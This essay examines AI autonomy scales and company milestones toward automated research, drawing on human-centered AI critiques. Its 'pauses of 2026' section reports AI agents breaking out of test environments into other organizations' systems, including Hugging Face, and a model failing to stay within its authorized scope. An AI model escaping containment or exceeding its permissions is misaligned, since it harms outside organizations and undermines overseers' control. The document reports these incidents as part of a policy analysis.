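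Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users. On average, they hoped that over the next decade AI would collaborate with people rather than replace them, and that it would take over the drudgery. Yet those who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. The respondents were frequent users, and many were programmers or managers, so the survey doesn't show what the public wants. It does suggest that people can want to collaborate with AI and still be glad to delegate to it, probably because they have different tasks in mind.

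### Money, competition and readiness

Demand from paying customers explains much of the move to agents. Simo told OpenAI's employees in March 2026 that the company was "orienting aggressively" toward highly productive uses and would pause its "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business customers. Axios described OpenAI as trying to catch up with Anthropic, whose coding tools had first impressed developers and then attracted other workers. In February, OpenAI had hired Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw agent. Losing business customers to a rival's agents would have given OpenAI good reason to do all this even without its five-level roadmap.

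Models had also become good enough to delegate to. Pachocki used to write his code in a text editor without autocomplete. In 2026 he gave AI models experiments that would once have taken him a week to code, and got them back after a weekend. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reported that he still didn't trust AI to design complex systems. He seems to have changed his habits because the models improved, and his belief in an automated researcher didn't lead him to delegate everything.

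OpenAI's charter and early coding agents such as Devin came before the five levels, so the order of events doesn't suggest that the scales started the move toward agents either. The levels could still have sped it up.

The evidence that a milestone affected how OpenAI used its resources is stronger for the automated researcher than for the five levels. The automated researcher has dates and the backing of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the company explicitly reorganized research around it. Commercial pressure explains that choice less fully, because customers were buying coding agents, not a system to run OpenAI's own research. But the commercial and research goals overlap a good deal. Pachocki described Codex, which OpenAI sells, as a very early version of the AI researcher, so improving it could both serve customers and advance the roadmap.

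### The pauses of 2026

If the milestones had strongly influenced these companies, they would likely have resisted anything that slowed them down. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns.

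OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training containers on 20 July and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Research teams had to rebuild their workflows inside a more secure environment, so the incidents redirected staff time as well as computing power. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

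The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Some leaders wanted to go further. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that Pachocki, who hoped for a slowdown, called AI an "alien mind". On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for government regulation and a broader slowdown across the industry. According to Ghaffary, President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax", while Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that AI companies would safely set their own pace.

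The milestone dates did not change. OpenAI declared its AI research intern finished in the planned month, one day after acknowledging another incident of misaligned behavior. It also repeated its March 2028 date for the automated researcher. Anthropic doesn't seem to have withdrawn 2027 as the year when Claude would be pioneering.

This could mean that the companies cared more about their dates than about their warnings, but there are more ordinary explanations. A two-week pause is under 2% of the 29 months between OpenAI's announcement and March 2028. Because computing power moved to other models so quickly, restricting Astra may have done little to slow the wider research program. The milestones are also vague enough that a company could lose a good deal of time and still meet them. The case that the milestones steered decisions would be much stronger if OpenAI had ended a pause early,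 or accepted a weaker safeguard, to keep to March 2028. No public evidence shows that it did either.

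## Whether a scale makes full autonomy look like the destination

In November 2026, OpenAI reported how much of its research agents could finish alone, and asked people not to read the figures as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement. The company evidently expected that some people would. Critics of autonomy scales have an explanation for this. None of them puts it in exactly this form, but together they suggest the following argument:

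1. A company describes progress in AI as a series of numbered levels.
2. People assume that a higher level is better.
3. The person's role shrinks as the numbers rise, until nothing is left of it at the last level.
4. People therefore come to see removing the person as an improvement.
5. Full autonomy ends up looking like the place where AI is heading anyway, although companies choose whether to build it.

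### Which steps depend on readers

Anyone can check steps 1 and 3 by reading the scale, and step 4 follows fairly directly from steps 2 and 3. Steps 2 and 5 are psychological claims, and numbering alone doesn't make them true.

People understand that a Category 5 hurricane is worse than a Category 2 because they know what the numbers mean. Whether they see a higher level of AI as better likewise depends on what they have heard about the levels. OpenAI presented its five levels as a way to track progress, which more or less implies that higher is better. SAE International wrote that its driving levels do not imply this.

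People can also think the top of a scale is best without expecting everything to reach it. The owner of a three-star hotel doesn't expect it to become a five-star one, and may not want it to. Levels of AI differ from hotel stars because AI systems have moved up them. Someone who heard that OpenAI reached Level 2 in 2024 and released agents in 2025 will probably expect Level 4 next, even if nobody has given her a reason to want it.

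In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) offers some second-hand evidence about how people read such scales. He quotes Thomas Sheridan, who co-authored the ten-level scale for undersea robots and was surprised by how seriously people had taken its level descriptions. Shneiderman also admits that he repeated the scale's one-dimensional picture in his own writing.

Shneiderman's reading of other people's work may be better evidence. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to choose a suitable level for each of a system's functions, but Shneiderman thinks the "underlying message" is that the goal is full automation. His table of the driving levels also calls Level 5 "full autonomy", although SAE International rejects that use of "autonomy". Either scales lead readers to see the top level as the goal, or he was too ready to find the message he objects to. Tom's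 Guide had no such motive, but it added the absence of human input to its description of OpenAI's Level 5.

These examples come from people who write about technology, and engineers or customers may use a scale differently. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which users misjudged what agents could do and when they had to take over. Some hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go with it. The study didn't examine scales, so it shows only that people can badly misjudge a system's autonomy. Step 2 is still an open question for most scales.

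### Human control as a second dimension

Shneiderman objects to drawing a line with human control at one end and computer automation at the other, because a designer who wants more of one then seems to have to accept less of the other. He draws a square instead, with automation along one side and human control along the other. One of his examples is a device that gives pain medicine to patients after surgery:

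- A drip that delivers a fixed dose has little automation and gives the patient little control.
- A pump that sets the dose from body sensors has more automation but gives her no more control, and the sensors can't tell how much pain she feels.
- A pump with a trigger gives her control with little automation. To prevent an overdose, it has to block further doses for six to ten minutes.
- A better pump lets her squeeze the trigger while software chooses a safe dose from data about her and her illness. It explains why it limits the medicine, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of such pumps from a control center.

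The last pump would be a step away from the patient, compared with the simple trigger, on a single line running from human control to full automation. Shneiderman's square measures automation and human control separately, so it shows that the pump adds automation while keeping the patient in control. The square also has a destination, but it is the corner where both are high, which still includes a person.

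He doesn't want every product in that corner. Airbags and pacemakers have to act before anyone could decide, so he accepts high automation with low human control for them. He puts playing the piano in the opposite corner, because people do it for the pleasure of mastering it. He also warns against too much automation or too much human control. Boeing's designers were so sure of one automatic system on the 737 MAX that they left it out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control lets a drunk driver start a car.

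*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) keeps this balance and treats over-automation and over-control as separate risks. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) is stricter. It treats any combination of high autonomy and low human control as a problem, a rule that would also cover airbags. Its own example is a trading algorithm that could destabilize a market before any trader could react.

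The weak point of the square is the word "control". A passenger in an elevator chooses the floor and the machine does the rest, so control and automation are both clearly high. The pain pump is less clear, because once software chooses the dose, the patient controls when she gets medicine but not how much. In research, an agent might choose the question, the data and the test before a person approves the project, and that person's high control would exist mainly in name. Shneiderman calls for objective measures of control and autonomy, which designers would need to apply his square to these harder cases.

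### A scale that serves as a warning

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) accepts that autonomy comes in levels but argues against building the last one, full autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and their two colleagues all worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines five levels by how much a model decides about the course of a program. At the lowest level, the model only produces output. At successive levels, it chooses between branches, chooses which function to run, decides whether to continue, and finally writes and runs new code. The paper also collects claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorts the benefits and risks under 14 values. It finds that more autonomy could help or harm some values, such as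 efficiency, but increases the risk to safety, security and privacy.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" opposes such agents mainly because people can only set limits on behavior they foresee, while an agent that writes its own code can start processes outside those limits. It cites a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The paper finds "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" and recommends semi-autonomous ones, which leave people some control.

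This is a reasonable case for caution, but Mitchell and colleagues classified published claims and did not measure how often systems at each level cause harm. They also overstate the rule that risk grows with the control a user gives up. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, the automatic safeguard blocked far more dangerous commands than people caught, so giving up control that people weren't really exercising reduced that particular risk.

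They also don't make clear which systems they want to rule out. A coding agent that writes a short script and runs it fits the highest level in their table, even if a programmer approves every step. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which might not cover the same agent if it works inside a sealed container.

Even so, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers and users widely adopt clear levels of autonomy. They use their scale like hurricane categories, with higher levels signaling more danger, so they presumably don't think that numbered levels always make the top one attractive. They also discuss the view that AGI would necessarily be fully autonomous, which would mean that building it goes against their advice not to build fully autonomous AI. They answer that people should keep some control over AGI too. OpenAI's charter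 includes high autonomy in its definition of AGI, so if the company followed this advice, it might have to stop short of its own goal.

### AGI as the only goal

Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote a broader criticism, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues against making AGI the field's guiding goal and says little about autonomy. It describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, and at least two of them would help explain step 5.

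"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" describes two traps that could make full autonomy look inevitable. In "Presuming Value-Neutrality", people present a goal as purely technical when it contains political, social or ethical choices. In a "Goal Lottery", incentives or luck lead a field to adopt a goal that has too little merit. One of the paper's examples is the emphasis on economic value in OpenAI's definition of AGI. People might forget that somebody chose full autonomy as a goal, perhaps because it sells or because researchers can easily score it.

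Another trap, "Normalized Exclusion", concerns the communities and experts who have no say in the field's goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite December 2024 reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. They doubt that emphasizing profits will produce the most useful products, especially for minority groups.

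"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" recommends that researchers choose specific goals, pursue many of them, and include more communities and disciplines in choosing them. OpenAI's automated research intern is a more specific goal than AGI because OpenAI specified the kind and length of task. OpenAI's automated researcher fits poorly with the advice to pursue many goals, since the company described it as its "North Star".

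Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that DeepMind's researchers made the disagreements about AGI clearer, and that levels tied to specific risks could reveal the values behind a standard. But they would still give up AGI as the guiding goal, because much of its appeal is that it unites the field behind one vision, and they want the field to have several. If it needs an overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. OpenAI already says that its AGI should benefit everyone, so this goal seems far too general to change what a company builds.

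### One agent and five roles for its user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, probably come closest to a scale that avoids the endpoint problem. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user, and they treat it as a decision separate from capability. They name each level after the user's role. (In DeepMind's table, the "consultant" is the AI, but here it is the user.)

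A hypothetical example illustrates the levels using a single agent that has the same model, tools and computer at each one. A user wants its help finding out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches as she browses, summarizes reports on request, completes her code | Direct all the work |
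| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan that she edits, then reads reports while she analyzes data | Take over any task at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks her which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable | Comment, pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Chooses the sources, data and report format, and asks her for passwords and approvals | Approve or refuse |
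| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report with code and charts | Read its logs or switch it off |

The model is equally good at every level. Level 1 or 2 would probably best suit a student who wants to learn how to analyze economic data, however capable the model is. A busy editor who only needs an overview might prefer Level 4. Feng and colleagues say that more autonomy doesn't simply make a better agent, and that the risks of Level 5 "may outweigh the benefits in most cases". They allow for exceptions, such as when the information is too complex for the user to understand, or when the agent works in a closed simulation where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

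This separates skill from autonomy more cleanly than DeepMind's table does, but the levels still rise from 1 to 5 as the user's role shrinks from operator to observer. If Feng and colleagues had reversed the order, the list would contain the same information, but people would probably see it as a scale of user control. Researchers could test step 2 by giving one group the original list, another the reversed list and a third the roles without numbers, then asking everyone to set up an agent for the same job. If the first group gave the agent the most freedom, that would be good evidence that numbering matters.

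A Level 5 agent also doesn't need the user and gives her no way to take part except an emergency off-switch, but a designer could separate these two features. An agent that could finish the report alone but let her step in whenever she liked has no obvious place on the scale. Yet that agent is close to the corner of the square that Shneiderman favors, and many people would presumably choose it.

The proposed test would also bring capability back into a scale that was meant to leave it out. Evaluators would first run an agent without any help and give it the highest rating, Level 5, if it passed every task. If it failed, they would add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passed. Its level would depend on the least help it needed to pass. A better model would need less help, so it could move up the scale even if nobody had redesigned the user's role.

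The proposed "autonomy certificate" fits the scale better. An independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent could operate with a given model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of these. A Level 3 certificate would set a maximum, and a company could be proud of an agent that stayed within it.

### Separating autonomy from power and permission

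Another way to make full autonomy look less like the destination is to rate other properties alongside it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base their autonomy levels on the driving levels, but they also rate agents on three other properties. One is efficacy, an agent's power to affect its surroundings, which they rate from 0 to 5. An agent with limited powers gets a 1 if it acts only in a simulation and a 3 if it acts directly on the physical world. A fully autonomous agent in a simulated economy could therefore rate lower on efficacy than a closely supervised robot, and neither would be ahead overall.

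Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also say that full autonomy is "not a desirable goal", because the person or group in charge loses control. They make an exception only if the system's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned and its capabilities are significantly limited. The last condition rules out almost any system that could do most cognitive work, so on their view full autonomy is especially unsuitable as the end of an AGI roadmap.

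Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how the oil company ExxonMobil separates what an agent can do, rated from C1 to C5, from what the company allows it to do, rated from A1 to A5. They compare this to an employee who is able to do something but still needs approval. They informally call the five permission levels "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off", and expect most applications to stay within the first three.

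They give two examples from ExxonMobil's own operations:

- One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan the whole repair from a general request, so they rate it C4. They keep it at A3, where a person approves important actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data.
- The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but only gives advice, which is A2. Engineers can't undo a wrong decision about equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

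Zheng and colleagues call such a gap "a deliberate governance choice", and the examples show that a company can make that choice. But the examples include no error rates or comparisons with a more autonomous version, so it isn't clear how much the lower permissions improved safety.

The framework also uses a system's capability as the upper limit on its permission, which makes a lower permission look a little like unused potential. It describes the advisory system as ready for "incremental autonomy advancement" once better checks exist. That may be sensible, but it presents A2 as a temporary stage before A3. The framework does, however, let the company move a system back down without deciding that it has become less capable.

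### In defense of the scales

Defenders of these scales can point out that nobody can warn about a level without naming it. DeepMind's table lists misalignment and concentration of power beside its top level, and Anthropic uses Epoch AI's levels to monitor a risk. If those scales stopped at AI that leads the work while a person approves it, regulators would have less reason to prepare for what might come next. Morris and colleagues also argue that a series of levels helps policymakers notice nearer risks instead of thinking only about the extreme ones at the end.

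A company can also put high autonomy last on its scale without recommending it. A system generally has to be more reliable before anyone can sensibly leave it alone for a week, so high autonomy tends to become practical later than low autonomy. The company may only be predicting when it will arrive. This is a good defense of the order, but a company that relies on it should avoid describing the later stages as better.

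DeepMind's researchers say that lower autonomy may be desirable even when a model could handle more. They write, "We may develop an AGI, but choose not to deploy it autonomously", so it would be unfair to accuse them of hiding the choice. They also cite Shneiderman's view that high automation and high human control can coexist, and call it compatible with their own.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and that its automated researcher will work under human supervision. Its leaders have also proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. If they mean this, the company is aiming for a world where people direct a lot of work done by AI. But setting priorities can be a small part of a project, and someone who sets them without understanding the results may not stay in charge for long.

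Independence can also be valuable in itself. If a village's flood pumps fail at three in the morning and the only engineer is asleep an hour's drive away, an agent that restarts them without waiting for her approval could save people's homes. The housing charity faces a slower version of the same problem because its solicitor can't see every tenant. Requiring human involvement therefore has drawbacks. Critics can accept this, as Shneiderman does for airbags, and still object to a scale that makes independence the goal for legal advice and scientific research as well.

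Companies would probably build highly autonomous systems even without a scale. Google built increasingly independent agents without numbering any levels, and OpenAI was aiming for autonomy years before it had a scale. This is a strong argument against blaming scales for the existence of autonomous agents.

That reply is weaker against someone who thinks scales change which choices people have to defend. If full autonomy is at the top, the solicitor who wants the system to wait for her questions has to explain why she stopped at Level 2, whereas if the roles have no numbers, anyone who wants to remove her from the work has to explain why. The charity might reach the same decision either way, but the scale could affect it because people often keep arrangements they haven't been asked to justify.

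### Where the criticism fits

The argument that a scale makes full autonomy look like the destination applies only if the scale's maker presents higher levels as progress and the last level has no role for a person. The argument is stronger if the maker gives no reason to stay at a lower level.

| Scale | Higher levels presented as progress | Human role at the top | Maker defends staying lower |
|---|---|---|---|
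| OpenAI's five levels | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Anthropic's three stages | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Google's agentic era | Yes | User directs the assistant | No, though users can leave agents off |
| OpenAI's intern and researcher | Yes | Supervision | Partly, by denying that it intends full self-improvement |
| Epoch AI's levels in Anthropic's index | No, a rise is a reason to check control | Little or none | Partly, in Anthropic's separate writing |
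| DeepMind's autonomy levels | Partly, because more capable AI unlocks them | AI consults people when necessary | Yes |
| The user roles of Feng and colleagues | No | Watching, and an off-switch | Yes |
| SAE International's driving levels | No | Choosing the destination | Yes |

None of these scales perfectly fits the argument that a scale makes full autonomy look like the goal. Companies that present their levels as progress mostly avoid saying that nobody will be in charge at the end, and the scales that describe a top level with almost no human role tend to come with warnings.

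The criticism fits OpenAI's five levels best. The company presented them as a measure of progress and gave no reason to prefer a lower level. It also didn't define the human role at Level 5, and at least one news outlet described that level as involving no people at all. The criticism fits Anthropic's three stages less well, because the word "collaborates" and the phrase "for you" imply that a person is involved until the last stage.

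The criticism that a scale makes full autonomy look like the destination applies least to the driving levels, at least as SAE International wrote them. It is nearly as hard to make against DeepMind's autonomy levels, although "fully autonomous AI" still comes last in the table and the advice that less autonomy may be better is easy to miss. OpenAI's automated researcher is harder to judge. Its official description includes supervision, so step 3 of the argument fails, but OpenAI could reduce that supervision to a formality and still call the result an automated researcher.

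OpenAI could answer part of the criticism with little effort by publishing its levels with a few examples of work that suits a Reasoner better than an Agent. The examples would show that there is a choice between them, but might not change much else. DeepMind's researchers have given such advice for years, and Google has kept building agents that need less and less attention from their users.
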